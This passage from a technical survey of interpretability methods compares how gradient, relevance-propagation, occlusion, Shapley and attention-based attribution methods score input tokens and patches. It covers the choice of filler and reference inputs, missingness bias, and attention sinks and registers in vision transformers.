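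Gradient maps of photographs also tend to be speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the gradient for one pixel while changing a picture too little for a person to notice, and found that it fluctuated sharply. They proposed averaging the map over $n$ noisy copies of the picture:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

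They recommended noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses about 50 copies, with noise of 5 to 20%.

SmoothGrad does little to fix saturation. With 20% noise, $b_1+b_2$ falls below the cap in about one in 5,000 noisy copies, so the beak's average gradient remains practically zero.

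The evidence for SmoothGrad was also visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged, among other things, whether the highlights were on the object rather than the background, which tests plausibility. They acknowledged that the speckle might reflect how the network really classifies.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input:

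$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the bird picture, this means fading in all three patches together. Until they are half visible, each half of the beak has a gradient of 0.7. After that, $b_1+b_2$ exceeds 1 and the gradient is 0. The average gradient is 0.35 for each half of the beak and 0.3 for the reeds, so the scores are complete. In practice, software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

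These scores match the Shapley values here, but integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same reference input. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, integrated gradients assign all the credit to $x_1$, because it is always the smaller value along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither input raises the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

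### Propagating relevance through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units that produced it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input tokens. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, a common rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\sum_k z_{kj}\bigr)}\,R_j.$$

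Each unit gets credit in proportion to its contribution, with a small $\varepsilon$ added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the total credit stays the same at every layer.

Transformers need more rules because an attention layer multiplies two things that both depend on the input. It computes a weighted average of "value" vectors from many tokens, using weights that it calculates from the tokens themselves. You et al. compare two ways of dividing the credit between the values and the weights. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the values. AttnLRP gives half to each, then traces the weights' half back to the tokens that determined the weights. A token that only influences the weights can therefore get credit under AttnLRP but not under CP-LRP.

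When a method splits a product's score equally between its two factors, the scores can depend on how the software groups the multiplications. Suppose the inputs to $x_1x_2x_3$ are 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the software computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, $x_3$ gets 12 and the pair gets 12, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The input ranked most important changes from $x_3$ to $x_1$, even though the function is the same. Occlusion gives all three inputs 24 in both cases.

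The bird classifier has a similar problem. If a programmer writes the cap as a single step that passes relevance through, each half of the beak gets 0.35. The cap can also be written as $1-\text{ReLU}(1-b_1-b_2)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU then outputs 0, so all 0.7 of the relevance goes to the constant 1 and none to the beak.

Recent software makes the rules easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines them for basic operations such as multiplication, so new architectures built from these operations need no new rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) implements them as gradient times input, with changes to how the backward pass handles products, normalisation and activation functions. With either approach, the scores still depend on how someone groups the factors in a product.

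You et al. tested both sets of rules on BERT, a language model, after training it to classify film reviews. CP-LRP agreed with occlusion more closely than AttnLRP did, mainly because of the middle and later layers. It is unclear how much weight this agreement deserves, since occlusion gives the beak a score of zero. AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete tokens in order of their scores.

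### Why the scores disagree

The methods produce two rankings of the same three patches.

| Method | Left half of beak | Right half of beak | Reeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad, 20% noise | about 0 | about 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shapley values | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
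| LIME, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| LIME, a third per hidden patch | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| LRP, cap as one step | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| LRP, cap built from a ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

These rows differ even though none contains a calculation error. Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a token to be absent, which reference input to use, which path to follow, which altered inputs to sample, and how to divide credit inside the network. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When two methods differ in these choices, their disagreement may provide no information about the model.

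No additive scoring method can fully solve the problem with the beak, because additive scores treat the effect of showing several tokens as the sum of their individual scores. Showing either half of the beak alone has an effect of 0.7, and so does showing both halves together, but two scores of 0.7 add up to 1.4.

### DePass

The newer methods for language models face the same difficulty in a different form. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, divide the computation on its way forward instead of tracing the output back. At the start, every position in the text holds only its own token's vector. DePass keeps a separate component for each input token and carries these components through the network:

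1. In attention layers, it keeps the original attention weights and applies them to each component separately.
2. In feed-forward layers, it divides each neuron's output among the components according to how strongly they match the pattern that activates the neuron.
3. At the end, it calculates how much each component adds to the score of the predicted word.

The scores add up exactly to the model's raw output for that word. But a neuron responds to the combined input in a nonlinear way, so there is no unique way to divide its output in the second step. If component $m$ matches the neuron with strength $a_m$, DePass gives it the share

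$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}.$$

Hong and colleagues tested this exponential rule against two others on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", using Llama-2-7b-chat. Masking the top-scoring tenth of the tokens changed the probability of the correct answer by an average of 80.8% with the exponential rule, 64.8% with a rescaled linear rule, and 59.4% with a simple proportional rule. All three rules divide up the same total, so completeness evidently doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

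The DePass paper also compares its method with gradient and attention methods on the factual prompts and on sentences where the model must identify which of two people receives something. On Llama-2-13b-chat, removing DePass's top tokens hurt the predictions substantially more than removing those chosen by the other methods. When the model was given only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally, with attention-based ones slightly ahead. So the evidence that DePass finds necessary tokens is stronger than the evidence that it finds sufficient ones.

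Another experiment used DePass to find misleading text. The researchers put a false statement before each question and trained a simple classifier to detect signs of untruthfulness inside the language model. An existing method, TACS, masks the tokens where those signs appear. DePass masks the same number of tokens, but chooses the input tokens that contributed most to the signs. On one set of factual questions, Llama-2-7b-chat got 57.5% right without the false statements and 10.2% with them. Masking raised the 10.2% to 25.7% with TACS and 43.1% with DePass. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better in ten of the twelve comparisons. TACS did better in the other two, both with Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

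Because DePass keeps the attention weights fixed, it gives no credit to a token for changing those weights, much like CP-LRP.

### Averaging over possible words

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, return to the idea of removing a token, but average over everything that could have stood in its place. For a prompt $p$ and a response $r$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

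$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_w B_i(w)\,P(r\mid p_{i\to w})},$$

where $p_{i\to w}$ is the prompt with word $w$ at that position and $B_i(w)$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt. Language models predict only from left to right, so they don't output $B_i(w)$ directly. Bayes' rule supplies it: multiply the probability of $w$ after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens once $w$ is in place, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

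A negative score means that the response would have been more probable, on average, with substitutes in the token's place. For example, one prompt began with the label "Passage", which Llama-3.2-1B splits into "Pass" and "age", and "age" scored negative. One of the substitutes that made the response more probable was "entence". Changing the label to "Sentence", or even to the nonsense word "Passentence", turned a muddled response into a coherent one.

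The sum in the formula's denominator includes the original word, so $A_i$ can't exceed $\log(1/B_i(p_i))$. If the context makes a word 98% certain, its score is at most 0.02, even if the model would fail completely without it. This limit gives predictable function words low scores without a stopword list, but it does the same to any essential word that the rest of the prompt implies.

Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on eight small models, from 137 million to about 1.7 billion parameters, with seven prompts. On six of the models, they compared it with five other methods, including occlusion and LIME, and found that it performed better than or close to them in most cases. Seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking. The method also requires a lot of computation because it tries every vocabulary entry at every position. Its main advantage is that the user has no settings to choose.

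### From scores to a selection

A user can keep the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, every token that scores above a threshold, or the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total score. A fixed threshold is hard to transfer between methods because some score changes in probability and others score raw outputs, which are on a different scale.

A rule that keeps a fixed share of the total score selects fewer tokens when the scores are more concentrated. Hong and colleagues report DePass scores for two possible next words after the prompt "The capital of France is". For "Paris", "capital" gets 8.94 and "France" 5.06, together 82% of the total, so a rule that keeps 80% selects only those two. The scores for "known", as in "is known for", are more spread out, and the same rule selects four of the six tokens. Integrated gradients gave "France" a score of 0.00 for "Paris", so no reasonable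 rule would have selected it.

A token's share of the total score is hard to interpret when some scores are negative. Scores of 5, 4 and −8 add up to 1, so the first token alone accounts for 500% of the total. Taking absolute values keeps each share between 0 and 100%, but the selection can then include tokens that count against the prediction. In "superb cast, dull plot", "dull" probably lowers the score for a positive review. Ranking by signed score leaves it out, but ranking by absolute value may place it first, even though removing it would strengthen the prediction.

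For pixels, the sign of the gradient can be less informative. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, though both are evidence for "ball". They got clearer attribution maps for everyday objects by taking absolute values, but considered the sign meaningful for white digits on black.

Gradient methods also have to combine several numbers into one score per token, because each patch or word piece enters the network as a long list of values, or channels. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, multiply each value by its gradient and add up the results. If two channels contribute 3.0 and −2.9, the token scores 0.1, whereas adding absolute values would give 5.9 and probably rank it much higher. They calculate these scores just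 before the last attention layer, where each patch's values already include information from other patches, so a high score for a patch of water could partly reflect a duck beside it.

A word's score can also depend on whether its pieces are scored separately or as one unit. DePass gave "Catal" 6.16 and "onia" 1.27, for a total of 7.43. When Hong and colleagues treated "Catalonia" as one unit from the start, it got 6.38. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report how they grouped tokens and whether they took absolute values, since either choice can change the explanation readers see.

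The top-$k$ rule works worst when tokens are redundant. With Shapley values, the top two patches in the bird picture are the two halves of the beak, at 0.35 each. Keeping both preserves a score of only 0.7, while keeping one half and the reeds would preserve the full 1. Because the second patch nearly duplicates the first, the selection leaves out the reeds and doesn't show that the classifier uses them.

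A finer grid can have the opposite effect. If smaller patches split the beak into three, and any one of them is still enough for the 0.7, each gets 0.23 and the reeds rank first at 0.3. The beak as a whole still contributes more than twice as much as the reeds, but a top-one selection would show only reeds.

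## What should replace a token that is removed?

Covering the reeds with grey gives the classifier a different picture, one with a grey square beside the bird. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) explains why many networks can't simply leave the region out. A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole picture, so it can't process a picture with a hole in it. A transformer can accept a shorter sequence of tokens, but that is also a different input.

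The replacement determines what an attribution score means, because the score compares the original input with the altered one.

| Replacement | What does the model predict... |
|---|---|
| Black, grey or the dataset's average colour | when a flat square covers this place? |
| Blur | without the fine detail here? |
| Inpainting (a generator paints in the gap) | when this place holds what its surroundings suggest? |
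| Dropping the patch | from the other patches alone? |
| Deleting the word | for the shorter text? |
| Mask token | when some unknown word stands here? |
| Padding token or a vector of zeros | when this position holds an empty filler? |
| Sampled words | on average, for words that could have stood here? |

Deletion is risky because the remaining words are also a text, and "not bad" without "not" gives the opposite verdict.

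Replacing single characters can also change how the input is split into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) discusses a DNA model that merges frequent strings of letters into single tokens. Replacing 20 to 50 letters with N, which stands for an unknown letter, gives this model 1.28 to 1.67 times as many tokens, so its output reflects the new splits as well as the lost letters.

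For language models, researchers disagree about whether a mask token is neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and argues that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. That seems right only if the model has learned what a mask token stands for. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a diffusion language model, which learns by predicting masked tokens, so mask tokens appear throughout its training. Models that generate text from left to right aren't trained this way, and the paper argues that padding tokens and zeros are as unfamiliar to them as mask tokens.

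The choice of filler doesn't always change the conclusion. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) replaced tokens with zeros, then repeated the test with padding tokens. With padding, one of its own methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers avoided using the markers for the start and end of a text as filler, since these can attract a lot of attention in a transformer. In the Qwen models, however, the padding token is also the end marker.

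### Why a black reference hides a black object

Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference input, so a pixel that equals the reference scores 0, however much the prediction depends on it.

Coots are mostly black. Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a classifier's score for "coot" is $1-x$, which has gradient $-1$. If we measure a pixel's importance by multiplying its difference from the reference by this gradient, a black pixel on the bird's body gets $(0-0)\times(-1)=0$ with a black reference and $(0-1)\times(-1)=1$ with a white one.

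*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same failure with a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts are not highlighted. It also gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0. If the reference is also 0, the reading gets no importance, even though it would be fatal. Black images are a common reference for eye scans, but *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects them for skin cancer because black is strongly associated with melanoma. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) still uses a black image as the reference to explain models that process both pictures and text.

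Using another colour as the reference only moves the blind spot to pixels of that colour. A blurred copy of the picture gives low scores to smooth areas, such as the middle of the coot's body, and random noise matches some pixels by chance, so those get low scores too. A reference that sets every pixel as far as possible from its actual value has no blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the picture, so it is a poor way to represent missing information.

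A common remedy is to average over many references. Expected gradients, the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), draws them from the dataset:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a random picture from the dataset, and $\alpha$ is a random point on the path from that picture to the input. If the average brightness at the coot pixel's position is 0.45, the pixel scores 0.45.

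Averaging can still give a score of 0 to a pixel that affects the output. If the output is linear in the pixel's value $x$, with coefficient $\beta$, and the average reference value is $\mu$, the score is $\beta(x-\mu)$, which is 0 when the pixel has exactly average brightness. With a nonlinear network, the comparisons with darker and lighter references needn't cancel.

The choice of reference can also change which method scores best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three methods on 500 photographs. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an average-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred one, where higher is better. The paper's own method scored highest of the three with the all-zero and blurred images, but another method beat it with the average-colour image, by 0.332 to 0.325.

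### Lost evidence or a strange input?

Covering a patch may lower the score because it removes evidence, or because it produces an input unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this form of the objection too weak. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the prediction to change. Their own objection is based on people's expectation that an explanation reflects what the model learned from data. Suppose a model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an explanation replaces the word with a mask token that never occurred in training. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token. That output is largely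 a product of the random starting weights and the training settings, so the explanation partly describes those.

Jain and colleagues measured how serious the problem can be for images by removing patches from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, they dropped the patches and kept the position information of the rest. With a quarter of each picture black, ResNet-50's answers were already largely irrelevant to the picture. With half black, they shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. ViT-S usually kept its answer or changed it to a related class.

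The main comparison varies both the network and the method of removal, but a further test separates their effects. Painting patches black caused much less bias in ViT-S than in ResNet-50, so part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. Dropping the patches reduced the bias further. In ResNet-50, other colours caused about as much bias as black. Blur caused less, but the researchers could still roughly recognise fully blurred pictures, so blur doesn't remove all the evidence.

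Missingness bias also made LIME nearly useless for explaining ResNet-50's predictions. When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME with eight reference colours, the top patches for different colours overlapped little more than random selections would. Removing those patches changed the network's predictions about as quickly as removing random ones. For ViT-S, removing the patches LIME selected for that model changed the predictions faster than any alternative.

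A more recent test with transformers found a smaller gap between removing tokens and blanking pixels. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains predictions about bird photographs part by part and compares each part's claimed contribution with the effect of removing it. In ViT-B, the rank correlation between the two was 0.91 when the researchers removed tokens and 0.81 when they blanked pixels. In the larger ViT-g, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.90, respectively.

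For text, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, classifying film reviews and judging how two sentences relate logically. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest with a mask token or an attention mask, which stops the rest of the network from using the removed tokens. On the reviews, a vector of zeros gave up to 10.45 points lower accuracy than a mask token for BERT, and deletion gave up to 4.72 points lower accuracy than an attention mask for RoBERTa.

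Accuracy with sampled words was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best replacement, which is surprising, since sampled words should produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that an input is out of distribution. But natural filler can also lower accuracy by adding evidence of its own. For example, replacing "superb" with "dull" keeps the text natural but supports the opposite label.

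### Training the model to accept gaps

If masked inputs cause problems because they are unfamiliar to the model, a developer can include them in training. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on masked text improved by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement then made almost no difference. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average.

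Training on masked text also changed how good a selection looked. The researchers tried random sets of words and kept those that best preserved the model's confidence. On the sentence pairs, the best sets left the ordinary model about 1.5 points more confident than the full text did, while the model trained on masked text became about 15 points less confident. The ordinary model had been answering confidently from fragments that no longer justified it once the model had learned to handle gaps.

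Jain and colleagues got a similar improvement by training ResNet-50 with half of the patches black, while the same kind of training hardly changed ViT-S. But a retrained network is a different model, so its explanations may not hold for the original. Retraining therefore suits a developer who plans for explanations before releasing a model, but doesn't help an auditor who has to explain one already in use.

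Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, offer a cheaper repair, MCal, which leaves the network unchanged. In their example, a network finds a tumour in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. MCal takes the network's raw class scores $z$ and corrects them with a linear formula:

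$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

It fits $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected outputs for masked inputs match the network's outputs for the full inputs. This takes six parameters for two classes but about a million for 1,000 classes, where the correction can overfit.

Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesigning the model did. The bias is the difference between the class frequencies with and without masking, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a model answers "healthy" for 50% of full scans and 80% of masked ones, the bias is about 0.19. Matching the frequencies isn't enough, though, because a model that ignored the masked scans and answered "healthy" at random half the time would have a bias of 0.

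The brain scans provide more direct evidence because LIME and SHAP selected patches that better preserved the prediction after the correction. But MCal uses only the class scores, so if the network produces the same scores for a masked scan with a visible tumour and one without, their corrected scores will also be the same for any $W$ and $b$. The explanation also describes the network together with its correction. Sridhar and colleagues intend this, but an auditor may want to know about the network alone.

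### Likely content or neutral content?

Inpainting makes the altered input look more natural by filling the removed region with realistic content, and it leaves the model unchanged. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, use it in LIME, arguing that grey or blurred patches leave visible artefacts that can mislead the classifier. A classifier could mistake black squares for a crossword puzzle, for example, and a realistic replacement avoids this. Medical researchers can also paint healthy tissue over a lesion to check whether the diagnosis changes.

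However, likely content can restore the evidence that the explanation was meant to remove. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If an explanation removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with snow again, and if it removes the dog, the generator adds even more snow. The problem could be worse for the bird classifier, because a good generator would redraw either half of the beak from the other half and replace the reeds with more reeds. Occlusion would then give all three patches a score of about 0. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) adds that a generator brings a second black box into the explanation.

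Neutral content avoids this because it doesn't depend on the rest of the picture. But a filler that looks empty to a person may not be neutral for a network. When Picard and colleagues gave a network pictures made entirely of common fillers, it confidently predicted a class for most of them. In their tests, the fillers that removed more information also pushed the inputs further out of distribution.

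They therefore built a neutral image for each network. They started from the average strength of coarse and fine patterns in the dataset, then rearranged the patterns until the signals entering the network's last layer were close to zero. This image removed information more effectively than ordinary fillers and stayed closer to the training data. It isn't perfectly neutral, because the last layer's constants can still favour some classes. *FRInGe* (2026) instead defines neutrality by the output. Its reference point is a prediction with maximum entropy, which spreads probability evenly over the classes.

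The two kinds of filler can also give different Shapley values to a token that the model never uses. Suppose a classifier scores 1 if it detects reeds and 0 otherwise, and half of the training pictures contain both reeds and mud while the other half contain neither. For a picture with both, grey filler gives Shapley values of 1 for the reeds and 0 for the mud. With likely filler, the average score is 0.5 when everything is hidden, and uncovering either the reeds or the mud raises it to 1 because each implies the other, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.25.

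Chen, Janizek and colleagues found this effect in health records from 25,535 people (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020). They trained a linear model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Body mass index still had a nonzero Shapley value when removed features were replaced with likely content, because it is correlated with measurements that the model did use. Its Shapley value was zero when the replacements were drawn at random, without regard to the visible features.

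Chen and colleagues argue that random and likely replacements suit different purposes. An applicant who was refused a loan, for example, needs to know which features the bank's model uses. In a test on loan data, the researchers ranked features using each kind of replacement, then changed the highest-ranked ones. The predicted risk fell much more when the ranking came from random replacements. With a linear model this had to happen, because the scores from random replacements equal the effect of setting each feature to its average, which is how the researchers changed the features.

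A biologist may care more about which genes affect a drug response than about the model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Replacing removed genes with values that were likely given the remaining genes spread the credit across the group and identified more of the 40.

Neutral content is therefore the better default when the selection should show which tokens a particular classifier uses, provided that the classifier can handle it. Training on masked inputs helps the classifier do so, but it also makes the two approaches differ less. A classifier trained on many images in which the mud is visible and the reeds are hidden can learn that the mud predicts the label too. Giving the mud some credit would then be accurate, because the retrained classifier uses it.

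## Why does attention often point to background?

Attention maps don't require choosing a filler, because nothing is removed from the input. A transformer already computes attention weights when it processes an input, so software only has to draw them over the picture. In many large image models, though, the brightest patches on the map lie outside the object, on background such as plain sky or bare wall.

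### From attention weights to a map

If $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, the weighted average that an attention layer computes for token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

The number $s_{ij}$ measures how well a query vector computed from token $i$ matches a key vector computed from token $j$. The second formula, called softmax, makes each token's weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The layer then adds $o_i$ to token $i$'s existing vector, a step called the residual connection. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different settings.

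Many classifiers also include a summary token, called CLS, which corresponds to no word or patch. It collects information from the other tokens layer by layer, and the classifier uses the token's final vector to make its prediction. An attention map usually shows the CLS token's attention to each patch in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

By the last layer, however, a patch's vector also contains information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout averages the heads, mixes each layer's weights with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

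$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}.$$

Suppose a two-layer network processes one patch of beak and one of water. In the first layer, the CLS token attends equally to both patches, the beak attends only to itself, and the water attends 90% to the beak and 10% to itself. In the second layer, the CLS token attends 20% to the beak and 80% to the water. A last-layer attention map ranks the water first, but rollout scores the beak at 0.405 and the water at 0.345, because much of the information the CLS token received from the water patch originally came from the beak.

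Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation with occlusion scores was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller for a film-review classifier, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout.

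Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout also gives the same ranking for every class. In a picture of a duck and a swan, it can't show which patches support "duck". Their method therefore weights the attention in each layer by gradients and relevance scores for a chosen class.

Attention maps and rollout also ignore the value vectors. If a token gets 90% of the attention but its value vector has a length of 0.01, it contributes 0.009. Another token with 10% of the attention and a value vector of length 1 contributes 0.1, more than ten times as much.

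### Patches that store something else

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced the bright spots to patches with unusually long vectors. They found the spots in DeiT-III, which learns from labelled pictures; OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures with captions; and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, didn't have them.

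In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches had a final vector with a norm, or length, between 0 and 100. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of patches exceeded it. These patches closely resembled their neighbours in the picture and were more common near its edges. They became distinct around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. Only the three largest of the six model sizes had them.

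To find out what the long vectors contain, the researchers trained linear models, called probes, to predict various things from a single token's vector.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | – |
| The patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
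| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Species of bird (accuracy) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

A high-norm patch of sky thus contains less information about the sky than an ordinary patch, but a probe can identify the bird from it almost as well as from the CLS token. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store, process and retrieve information about the whole picture. The probes are good evidence that these patches store such information, but weaker evidence that the network retrieves it, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

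As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues proposed giving the network somewhere else to store this information. They retrained the models with extra tokens, called registers, which start with learned values and don't correspond to any part of the image. The high-norm patches disappeared. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, though the researchers generally used four. A register predicted the type of aircraft about as well as a high-norm patch had (71.1% against 73.3%), so the information had moved to the registers.

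With the cleaner features that registers produce, the success rate of LOST, a program that finds objects without labels, rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 on one standard set of photographs. With OpenCLIP, it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST was using OpenCLIP's value vectors, which showed no trace of the outliers even without registers. A patch can evidently stand out in the attention map even when its value vector lacks whatever makes it stand out.

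### First words and separators

Language models have similar tokens, which researchers call attention sinks because they absorb attention almost regardless of content. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. Special tokens, such as sentence separators, can also be sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, attributes the different location of sinks in image models partly to reading order. Image patches can all attend to one another, so a sink can form anywhere, and it often forms on uniform background.

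Reading order alone can distort a ranking. Suppose a two-layer model processes "great film, superb cast" from left to right, and every word divides its attention equally between itself and the words before it. If we ignore residual connections, rollout from the last word gives "great" 0.52, "film" 0.27, "superb" 0.15 and "cast" 0.06. The earlier words score higher only because more positions can attend to them. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend correcting for it before using rollout on left-to-right models.

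Real sinks also have a second cause. Softmax forces each head to distribute a total weight of 1, even when the head has nothing useful to add. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes how a head can get around this by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which makes the result close to zero too. The paper contrasts this null sink with a broadcast sink, which can look identical on an attention map but has a value vector of ordinary length and adds the same content to many tokens.

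Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in the largest DINOv2 model. Broadcast sinks were concentrated in the deeper layers, while null sinks were concentrated in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. When the researchers intervened on sinks in pretrained image models, setting a null sink's value to zero changed the final patch vectors very little, but forcing the head to attend elsewhere changed them much more. For broadcast sinks, both interventions changed the patch vectors substantially.

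However, replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from a different picture had a much smaller effect, so the tested heads seem to distribute largely the same content for every picture. This complicates the idea that a patch stores information for the model to read. The high-norm patch may well contain information about the bird's species, but these heads don't necessarily pass it on.

Attention can be similarly misleading in models that process both pictures and text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) removed sinks among the image tokens and found that, in models with full attention, the freed attention went to a sink in the text rather than to the object in question. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same.

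### Registers without retraining

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the network that create the outliers in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In a mid-sized OpenCLIP model, the outliers appeared after the feed-forward step of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on those patches. The researchers could move the outliers to any position by editing the activity of neurons like these, and could arrange them in the shape of a heart.

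They then added an empty token to the input and moved the outliers there. Without any extra training, the model's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. For DINOv2, this test-time register raised LOST's success rate from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. Since the edit cleaned up the attention map without changing accuracy, the original bright spots were poor evidence of which parts of the picture the model needed.

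The outliers themselves do matter. When Jiang and colleagues switched off the neurons instead of moving their activity, OpenCLIP's accuracy dropped by about 20%.

Another experiment used the outliers to erase part of a picture from the computation. Some image models can misclassify an object when someone writes the name of another object on it. This trick worked on 50.5% of the test pictures, but on only 7.5% after the researchers moved the outliers onto the patches with writing. Covering the writing in the picture instead gave 7.6%. These results support the claim that an outlier patch loses its original content, using evidence from the model's behaviour rather than from a probe.

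### Do long vectors explain the maps?

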